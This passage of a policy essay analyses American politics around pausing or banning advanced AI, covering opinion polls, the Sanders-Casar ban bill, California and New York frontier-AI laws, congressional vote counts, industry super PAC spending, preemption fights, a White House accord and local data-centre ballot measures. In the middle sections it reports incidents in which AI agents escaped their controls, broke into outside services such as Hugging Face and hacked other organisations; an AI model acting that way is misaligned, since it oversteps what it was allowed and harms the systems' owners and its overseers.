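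The bill also lets other advocacy groups look moderate by comparison, as the contrast argument predicts. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". However, he had favoured an enforceable deal with China before the sponsors announced the bill, and there is no sign yet that the contrast has won him any votes in Congress.

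### Most voters supported a pause in 2023

The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults in April 2023, weeks after the pause letter, and found that 51 per cent supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar proposal. Common Dreams reports that 68 per cent supported the proposal and 25 per cent opposed it.

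Support was 17 points higher in the 2026 Data for Progress poll than in the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, but the polls differ in several ways. Rethink Priorities let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a pause, and about a fifth did. In the Data for Progress poll, only 7 per cent didn't take a side. Among people who took a side, support was 67 per cent in 2023 (51 ÷ 76) and 73 per cent in 2026 (68 ÷ 93), a rise of about six points.

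The questions were also about different policies. Data for Progress combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so someone who supported only one had no clear answer. It also interviewed likely voters rather than all adults, and it probably sympathizes with the bill's sponsors. YouGov polls from April 2023, which used different wording again, found that roughly 60 to 70 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause. If those polls are the better comparison, support may not have risen.

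Another poll shows how much people's answers depend on the options they are offered. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults for its 2025 statement. About 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was proven safe, or ever, while only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. Few people will choose an option that sounds reckless, so the share who would oppose an actual ban could be higher than 5 per cent.

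In the *Fortune* article *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) cites September 2026 polls by the *Wall Street Journal* and *Politico* as evidence that Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause, but gives no percentages from either. Krueger founded Evitable, which campaigns for a pause. The Data for Progress results do support his claim of cross-party support, since 63 per cent of Republican voters and 72 per cent of Democrats backed the proposal.

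Most voters who had an opinion supported a pause more than three years before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. This doesn't fit Overton's sequence well, because politicians moved a lot after public opinion had moved little, if at all. It fits better with the idea that legislators either underestimated existing support or thought that few people would vote on the issue. To tell these two explanations apart, we would need a survey that asked legislators in both 2023 and 2026 what their constituents wanted, and none seems to exist.

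The local votes on data centres in November 2026 also leave it unclear what the public wants. Krueger believes voters were also objecting to AI development itself. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, argues that they were mainly objecting to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Landes's reading is safer because the ballot measures were about construction, and a voter could oppose a nearby data centre while wanting AI to advance as fast as possible.

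### What the timing reveals

Sanders's September bill would stop the development of advanced AI. His office said the bill was necessary because systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their controls or accessed outside systems without authorisation. These incidents may explain why he went further than his March bill, which would have put a moratorium on data-centre construction. They can't explain why he took up the issue, because he had asked for a slowdown and introduced the March bill before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

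MeriTalk lists several such incidents. OpenAI's models reached four other publicly available services besides Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test gave it internet access. Because three companies were involved, politicians could no longer treat the problem as one firm's carelessness.

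The incidents had a clearer effect on people who had not been campaigning for a pause. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill-switch bill less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Lawler and his Democratic co-sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, cited the attack when they announced theirs. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties also cited escaped agents when they urged their leaders to speed up pending AI bills. These accounts may overstate the incidents' influence, since politicians would rather say they are responding to an attack than to a lobbying campaign.

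Warnings from insiders came too late to explain the ban proposal. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, five days after Sanders and Casar announced their plan. He said many colleagues privately feared that superhuman systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, considers present models low-risk but has put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Data for Progress released its poll the day after Coxon resigned, so it had probably finished most interviews before the news spread.

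The insiders probably did help the bill once it existed. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly endorsed it while working for companies it would restrict, and both might face consequences at work. Their jobs make them hard to dismiss as outsiders who don't understand the technology. They are also hard to accuse of exaggerating to promote their employers' products, since the bill would stop their employers from training the next ones.

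Amodei's essay asking for a slower pace appeared on 12 September, after the ban announcement but before Warren backed a pause. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with him. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* suggests that the companies' talk of slowing down gave Sanders's proposal credibility. That is plausible, because opponents can't easily call a slowdown absurd when the people who would lose money from it are asking for one. Trump took the opposite view and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

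Warren spoke after the incidents, the resignation, the essay and the assembly, any of which could have persuaded her. She may also have followed Sanders. In Granovetter's model, Sanders would be the legislator willing to act alone, and Warren would have a slightly higher threshold. But several legislators responding independently to the same news within a few weeks would look much like a cascade, and the dates aren't enough to tell which happened.

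Fears about jobs and electricity bills had been building for longer. The share of Americans who were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from 41 to 53 per cent in a year, according to a survey by the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago. At the Pro-Human Assembly, Sanders still warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. These fears explain his early interest and give him a larger audience than warnings about extinction would, but they don't explain why he wanted to ban superintelligence, since a ban wouldn't lower household electricity bills in the near term.

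### Comparison with Britain and the European Union

The incidents did not cause the whole shift, because some politicians in Britain had moved before July 2026. More than 100 parliamentarians there had supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems by December 2025, after the group had spent about a year briefing them individually. Organised campaigning can evidently win endorsements without a dramatic accident. But most of those parliamentarians were not ministers or party leaders, and signing a campaign statement takes much less commitment than sponsoring a bill with prison sentences.

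The European Union adopted binding rules for powerful models in 2024. Its AI Act uses the same threshold as the Sanders-Casar bill, 10²⁵ operations, but a company that crosses it can keep training. The company must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect its model from theft. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, two years before the pause letter, so the pause movement didn't start it. Twelve members of the European Parliament did respond to the letter in April 2023 by calling for a global summit, though they rejected its more alarmist statements.

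Neither case cleanly separates the effect of campaigners from the effect of incidents. British and European politicians also read about the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't serve as a comparison group for what happened after July. Both cases do show that politicians can come to support testing and reporting rules through ordinary legislative work. Support for a ban or a pause seems to require something more, which in the United States was most likely the incidents.

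### What campaigners supplied

In political science, a policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. The incidents gave legislators a problem they could describe in a sentence, and campaigners had spent three years preparing proposals.

SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety's political arm helped sponsor, would have required companies to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill, which appeared in Congress within two weeks of the Hugging Face attack, contained the same basic idea. They may have thought of it independently, since a shutdown mechanism is an obvious response to agents that escape. But legislators had less to invent because California had already debated how such a rule would work.

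The evidence for the ban on superintelligence is similar. The Future of Life Institute proposed it in a short public statement eleven months before Sanders adopted the idea. Sanders and Casar made their ban permanent, although the institute's was conditional, and the sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. This suggests that campaigners supplied the idea rather than a finished text.

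They also supplied material that a senator could quote. In March 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office issued a press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, that cited the 2023 pause letter and its signatories. It also cited Hassabis, who had told a journalist in January that he would support a pause if others joined. A few months before that, Trazzi had gone on hunger strike to demand a similar promise. The demand, Hassabis's answer and the senator's argument came in that order, but the journalist might have asked the question anyway.

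The assembly gave politicians a venue to call for AI restrictions together. Sanders and Bannon could each have done so in separate speeches, but they probably wouldn't have done so at the same event without an organiser to invite them. Their joint appearance made it harder to dismiss the demand as belonging to one party. The Future of Life Institute had the money, the contacts and the reputation on both sides to arrange this. A new group formed after the July attack would have struggled to do the same.

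The summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation helped campaigners, but campaigners didn't cause the break-ins, and there is no evidence that they persuaded Coxon to resign. They may not have created the majority for a pause either, since YouGov and Rethink Priorities found it within weeks of the first letter, before most campaign groups existed. The letter at least gave pollsters a reason to ask. Without the campaign, Congress would probably still have responded to the incidents in 2026 with bills to test AI systems and shut them down, but a bill to ban superintelligence so soon afterwards seems much less likely.

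Sanders had new events to cite in his Senate speech on 2 December. Hindustan Times reports that he listed disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and an outage of a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. Amodei had just announced that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model, according to International Business Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Sanders also quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who had signed the institute's statement in 2025. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats will control Congress.

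## How a wider range becomes law, and what stops it

Sanders's ban on superintelligence will probably fail even in a Democratic Congress. To become law, a policy that politicians can safely propose still needs a committee chair who will hear it, majorities in both chambers and an executive who will sign it. Opponents can block it at any one of these stages.

### Why ideas wait for years and then move quickly

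In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon examined why governments take up some subjects and ignore others, drawing on 247 interviews over four years with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Officials start to see a condition as a problem, often after a crisis or an alarming statistic. Specialists circulate proposals and keep those that look workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Elections replace officials, and interest groups gain or lose strength.

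For Kingdon, a policy window opens when a problem, a proposal and favourable politics come together. The proposal often exists before the problem, because advocates keep a favourite solution ready and attach it to whatever crisis arrives. Kingdon called these advocates policy entrepreneurs. The kill-switch bill fits his account, since SB 1047 had already set a precedent for it.

A policy window can also close. The crisis may fade from the news, sympathetic officials may leave, or policymakers may feel that they have dealt with the problem, even if the law they passed was weak. This makes modest laws risky for campaigners who want more.

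Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that AI safety advocates had misused their first big opportunity to influence policy, which came with ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They tried to regulate dangers that had mostly not appeared yet, so the costs were immediate while the benefits were hypothetical. Some policymakers got an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and advocates lost credibility when the early evidence was milder. Opponents also got to know each other and practised their arguments during the fight over SB 1047. Leicht thought advocates should have put more effort into expert bodies such as the government AI safety institutes, and saved binding rules until the danger was easier to see.

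He was right about the opposition, which had a campaign fund of about $100 million within a year. His advice about institutions looks weaker. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name in 2025. California and New York both passed frontier AI laws that year, before the break-ins of summer 2026, though neither was as ambitious as SB 1047.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain the timing differently in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave most to a small community of officials, companies and experts, and policy barely changes for years. If a subject's public image turns bad, other committees, courts and state governments take an interest, which attracts more critics and attention, and the community can quickly lose control. In later work on federal budgets, Jones and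 Baumgartner found that most yearly changes were tiny, but very large ones were much more common than they would be if the changes followed a bell curve.

People who lose in one institution look for a friendlier one. AI safety advocates went to California when Congress would not act. Companies that dislike the states' laws have since asked Congress to override them.

Both theories explain events better than they predict them. An observer can call any success an open window and any failure a window that closed too soon, which is the same circularity found in the Overton window. A burst of change could also go against the campaigners, for example if Congress suddenly abolished state AI laws. The theories are more useful for their practical advice that a group hoping to benefit from a crisis needs a sponsor and a draft bill before it happens.

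### From a sponsor to an enforced rule

Finding a sponsor is the easiest step, because it takes only one legislator. The committee stage is harder, because a chair can kill a bill by never scheduling it, and then nobody has to cast a vote that campaigners could use against them at the next election. The bill then needs a majority in each chamber and the signature of a president or governor.

A signed law may still do very little. An agency usually has to decide what the law's terms mean, who must file which forms, and by when. Companies send lawyers to argue over the details, and a new administration can delay or rewrite the rules. Someone then has to enforce them. A regulator without engineers may not notice that a company has broken its own safety plan, and an attorney general may prefer easier cases.

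Suppose a bill has an independent 70 per cent chance of passing each of six stages, from finding a sponsor to enforcement. Its chance of becoming an enforced rule is about 12 per cent (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). Opponents who halve the chance at a single stage reduce that to 6 per cent. To double the original 12 per cent by improving every stage equally, supporters would have to raise the chance at each to nearly 79 per cent.

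Bills also tend to shrink as they advance, because sponsors can improve the chances of passage by making concessions. The American laws on frontier AI show how much can be cut.

### What California demanded and what it got

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train, a threshold that probably no model on the market met at the time. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage.

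The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Hinton, Bengio, Musk and the actors' union supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

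Wiener made his largest concessions in August. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and perjury penalties for developers who misled the state, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The legislature passed the bill comfortably. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Two-thirds of each chamber could have overridden him, but California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

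Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around their recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Developers with models above the same computing threshold and annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. Frontier developers must also tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious risks.

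The bill no longer contained a shutdown requirement or a ban on dangerous releases. An intermediate version would have restored outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that provision before the final vote. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, and Anthropic endorsed it. Trade groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

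### New York and the later bills

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, included a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Encode supported the bill, and technology trade groups fought it.

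Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, stricter than California's, and created an oversight office in its financial regulator.

| Bill | Outcome | Published safety plan | Outside audit | Deadline for incident reports | Ban on dangerous releases |
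|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | Yes | Yearly | 72 hours | Yes |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | No | 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Yes | No | 72 hours | No |

In California in 2024 and New York in 2025, the legislature voted to restrict the release of dangerous models, but the governor kept the restriction from becoming law. This weakens the idea that a wider range of acceptable policy helps mainly by moving legislators, since they had already moved far enough in both states. Governors get more of the blame than legislators if a large industry leaves the state, and one person is easier to lobby than a chamber.

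More bills followed in 2026, including SB 315 in Illinois. In California, some of the debate shifted to who should check the companies' claims. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI systems. Developers with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The nonprofit Fathom promoted the idea. Its obvious weakness is that private certifiers might compete for business by being lenient while injured people lost a way to sue.

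The original version of AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It would not have required any company to hire an auditor. California did have a law on independent oversight by September 2026.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act limits the pace of AI development. Companies must describe their precautions and follow them, but they can train a model ten times larger and still comply with both laws. SB 1047 would have come closer to limiting the pace because it imposed duties before training began and could have prevented companies from releasing some models, which would have given them less reason to build those models. But it also set no ceiling on a model's size or capability.

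An independent audit might slow a company down if the company had to pass it before starting its next training run. An audit that ends in a report to the board or the public would slow the company only if someone acted on the report.

### The votes in Washington

A federal law would cover the whole country but must clear more veto points. Democrats had won 260 House seats by early December, with two races undecided (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). They and allied independents will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44 (CBS News, 2026, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*).

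| Stage | Votes needed | Democratic votes in January 2027 | Republican votes still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | at least 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | at least 260 | up to 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These figures assume that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill, which is very optimistic for a ban on superintelligence. The bill could lose 42 Democratic votes in the House and still pass. In the Senate, it would need another Republican vote for each Democrat who opposed it.

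The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, then only a simple majority to pass it. Some budget bills can avoid the 60-vote requirement, but Senate rules restrict them to taxes and spending, so a pause on training models would not qualify. The president can also veto any bill, including a budget bill.

A testing bill could conceivably win four Republican votes, since Hawley has already sponsored one. Overriding a Trump veto of a pause would take eleven, a quarter of the Republican senators. That is very hard to imagine, because he has repeatedly rejected slowing AI down and treats it as a race with China. A pause is therefore very unlikely to become federal law before 2029 unless he changes his mind.

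Until January, the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, is another obstacle. In September 2026 some House Democrats asked him to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports that Johnson had told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," and added that the companies were free to slow down by themselves.

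Democrats will take control of the House schedule, and Hakeem Jeffries is in line to become Speaker. Democrats will also chair the committees, so AI bills are much more likely to get hearings, though they still have to compete for time. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes a 100-day agenda focused on living costs and oversight of the Trump administration, with early votes planned on Medicaid and health insurance credits. Baumgartner and Jones would expect an issue outside those priorities to wait unless another crisis forces it onto the agenda.

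A majority can hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's signature. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a great many subpoenas. A subpoena can't be used to make a company stop training models, but it might uncover incidents that companies have kept quiet, which would strengthen the case for a later bill.

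### What the industry's money bought

The companies and investors threatened by regulation had prepared for this fight. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation under a single set of national rules, launched in August 2025. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors.

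A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic, but it poorly represents the movements that want a pause. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI, so most of the political money on either side came from people who want AI development to continue.

NDTV Profit gives these results for the 2026 elections.

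| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Leading the Future's 85 per cent success rate is a poor measure of its power, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Donors to safe candidates are usually paying for access after the election, which can be valuable to a group that mainly wants to block bills.

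The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan after writing the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that regulating AI is politically dangerous, though other legislators might conclude that it is.

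The attack on Bores also hurt the network. It mobilised supporters of regulation, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

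Smaller groups on the other side had some successes. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Two politicians behind earlier state AI laws, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, also won House seats. Rutinel was a leading supporter of Colorado's law.

The 2026 election results are weak evidence that voters cared about AI. Democrats won nearly everywhere, and voters were angry about prices and the war with Iran. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI. In a post-election poll reported by Mother Jones, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. This is better evidence, but people can call several issues crucial, and the question combined superintelligence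 with electricity bills.

Money doesn't reliably buy policy positions either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. But opponents of regulation don't need a majority in Congress, because 41 senators can block a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman reminded its critics that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes".

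Election spending is also only the visible part of the industry's political activity. A CalMatters analysis cited by *Mother Jones* found that Google, Meta and other large technology interests supplied at least 20 per cent of the contributions to legislative races in California. If a legislator quietly removes an audit requirement in committee, campaigners have little to attack.

### The fight to override state laws

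An AI company would gain much more from federal preemption than from defeating one candidate. A federal law that overrode state laws could remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act at once and prevent other states from passing stricter ones.

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Senate rules restrict such bills to budget matters, so the Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal money, mainly for broadband. Republican governors and child-safety groups joined Democrats in opposing it. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

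That count exaggerates how much senators disliked the idea. Ted Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and the moratorium was clearly going to lose. Kuran's account of public preferences would predict this, because a senator gains little by standing alone for a losing position.

Preemption came back within months. Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but could not get enough support. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An order can't repeal state laws, so the task force has to persuade judges that they are invalid. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override many state rules.

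UA.News reports that preemption was still a central dispute between the rival political committees when the midterm campaign ended. A preemption bill is now harder to pass because it must get through a House that Democrats control. The same veto points that protect AI companies from a federal pause also make it harder for Congress to override state laws.

Democrats might still accept preemption in exchange for federal safety rules. Companies could reasonably argue that one good national law is better than 50 inconsistent ones. Whether campaigners should take that deal depends on the federal rules and on how easily Congress could strengthen them later. A weak federal law that barred states from going further would be worse for campaigners than no law, because in the United States only states have passed binding rules on frontier developers.

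### The same problem in Europe

In the European Union, a bill needs the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, meaning at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 per cent of the population between them. No president can veto it. Getting a bill proposed is harder, because with few exceptions only the European Commission can propose legislation. A single sympathetic member of the Parliament can't introduce a bill, as Sanders did in the United States.

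The EU's duties on the most powerful models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers are stronger than anything in SB 53, but they don't limit the pace of training either.

Opposition continued after the law passed. European companies asked for a delay, and in 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the main duties on general models in place. Leicht had warned in 2024 that the act was unpopular in the member states that mattered most to AI and had used up much political goodwill. The delay supports his warning, although the rules that mattered most to him stayed in place.

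### Voluntary promises and modest laws

The White House chose an approach that needed no votes. On 29 September 2026, sixteen days after Johnson said that companies could slow themselves down, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

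IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, including for the ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and will make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive the results and see that the company fixes any problems.

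The accord is only a page long. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The voluntary accord promises outside audits, a requirement California's legislators had removed from SB 53. A company may find an audit easier to accept when it can choose the auditor and faces no fine for a bad result. The accord doesn't require a company to stop or slow training if the auditor finds a problem.

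Some supporters of regulation would call this a first step. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Voluntary commitments have become law before. Leading AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish plans for managing severe risks, and SB 53 made such plans compulsory for large developers the next year. Small laws also create offices, expertise and records. If a company has to report that an agent escaped its test environment, legislators can use the report to argue for a stricter bill.

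The Seoul example doesn't show that a pause would become law the same way, though. California mostly required large companies to do what several of them already did, and a promise that takes little effort to keep is easier to turn into law than one that would delay a product.

The opposing view is that modest measures reduce the pressure for stronger ones. A legislator can cite the accord to tell worried voters that the problem is under control, and the policy window closes. Before the signing, Casar told reporters that letting companies base their commitments on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call.

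Experiments on environmental policy lend some support to this concern. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) found that modest voluntary programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Because Microsoft did not sign, the accord may therefore relieve less of the pressure for strict regulation than it otherwise would have.

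In another set of experiments, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a mild measure that encouraged households to use green energy. Telling them how little the mild measure would achieve removed the effect. If the same holds for AI, campaigners can welcome a weak law without losing support for a strong one, as long as they keep explaining what the weak one leaves out.

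The states' experience fits neither view perfectly. Wiener got SB 53 enacted only after giving up most of what made SB 1047 strict, and New York then weakened its own bill to match. But California returned to independent oversight within a year, so SB 53 evidently didn't satisfy everyone. The incidents of summer 2026 may have done more than SB 53 to keep the subject under discussion. Without them, legislators might have regarded the published safety plans as enough.

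## Local opposition to data centres

Veto points make a national pause on AI very unlikely, but they help opponents of a data centre, because the developer needs approval to build. Residents who persuade one planning board can stop a project worth billions of dollars, regardless of national opinion. Local opponents often used this advantage in 2026, though few of them were trying to slow AI.

### How residents stop a project

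A developer often starts by asking the local council to rezone farmland for industry. Opponents fill the hearings, as they did in Howell Township, and the council may refuse. If it approves the rezoning, residents in many places can petition for a referendum. Opponents of a $6 billion project in Wilmington, Ohio, needed only 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, and voters reversed it in November.

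Residents can also oppose data centres by challenging their tax breaks. In April 2026, 66 per cent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to make the city ask them before creating any large special tax district, a common way to pay for a development's roads and pipes out of future property taxes. In *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, Krawczyk (2026) called the vote the first test of data centres at the ballot box.

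The project also needs electricity. Some developers build their own gas turbines, but many connect to the existing grid because it is quicker, according to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*. State commissions regulate the utilities, and in Georgia voters elect the commissioners. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats won two seats there in 2025 and a third in November 2026, which gave them control of the commission for the first time since 1996. A commission can make it expensive for data centres to use the grid even if no town objects to them.

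Relae, which tracks data-centre projects, counted 16 that community opposition stopped between July and September 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments blocked 11 of the 16, seven through formal denials and four through zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five.

Suppose a project needs five independent approvals and has an 80 per cent chance of getting each. Its chance of getting all five is about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But a developer who can try three towns with the same odds has about a 70 per cent chance of building in at least one.

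Inaction also favours the residents, because if a council does nothing, the field usually stays a field.

Opponents also run into obstacles. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. In Joplin, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. A proposed moratorium in Pulaski County, Arkansas, got eight votes when it needed ten, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Arkansas County’s Data Center Moratorium Failed Over Vote Miscount* (2026). Officials in Hood County, Texas, rejected a moratorium twice in one month because they feared a lawsuit, according to Heatmap's *One Wind Farm Dies in Kansas, Another One Rises in Massachusetts*. Small governments can't easily afford a long court case against a large developer.

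### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and supporters of limits won 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts differ. *Ballot measures signal tougher local terms for data-center expansion* (Chen, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's count of 47 decided measures, of which 46 favoured limits. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports 44 approved restrictions and one defeat.

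Ballotpedia's total is higher partly because it covers the whole year, and voters had already decided four measures by 11 August (Ballotpedia, 2026). The figure of 44 comes from a consultancy that seems to have divided up the November votes differently, and it includes 21 restrictions in Ohio. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists 21 only if each of Wilmington's four rezoned parcels is counted separately and recall elections are excluded. Counting Wilmington as one vote would remove three of the four extra measures. All three counts record one industry win, in Harwood, North Dakota.

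The measures varied a lot in what they did, as these examples from Ohio show.

| Measure | Place | Share of voters in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | Hubbard | 76% |
| Ban on data centres above 25 megawatts | Trenton | 80% |
| Reversal of four rezonings | Wilmington | at least 79% |
| Noise limits, and a bond to back developers' promises on jobs and tax revenue | Perry | 87% |
| Citywide vote on any very large development | Grove City | 55% |
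| Zoning review of "higher-impact development" | Sprigg | 53% |

Caps on electricity use were the most common approach, especially in the Midwest. A limit of 25 megawatts allows an ordinary data centre but rules out the huge campuses that AI companies want. Critics quoted by The National Law Review say the number has no clear technical basis. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless voters reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other places adopted pauses as short as 180 days.

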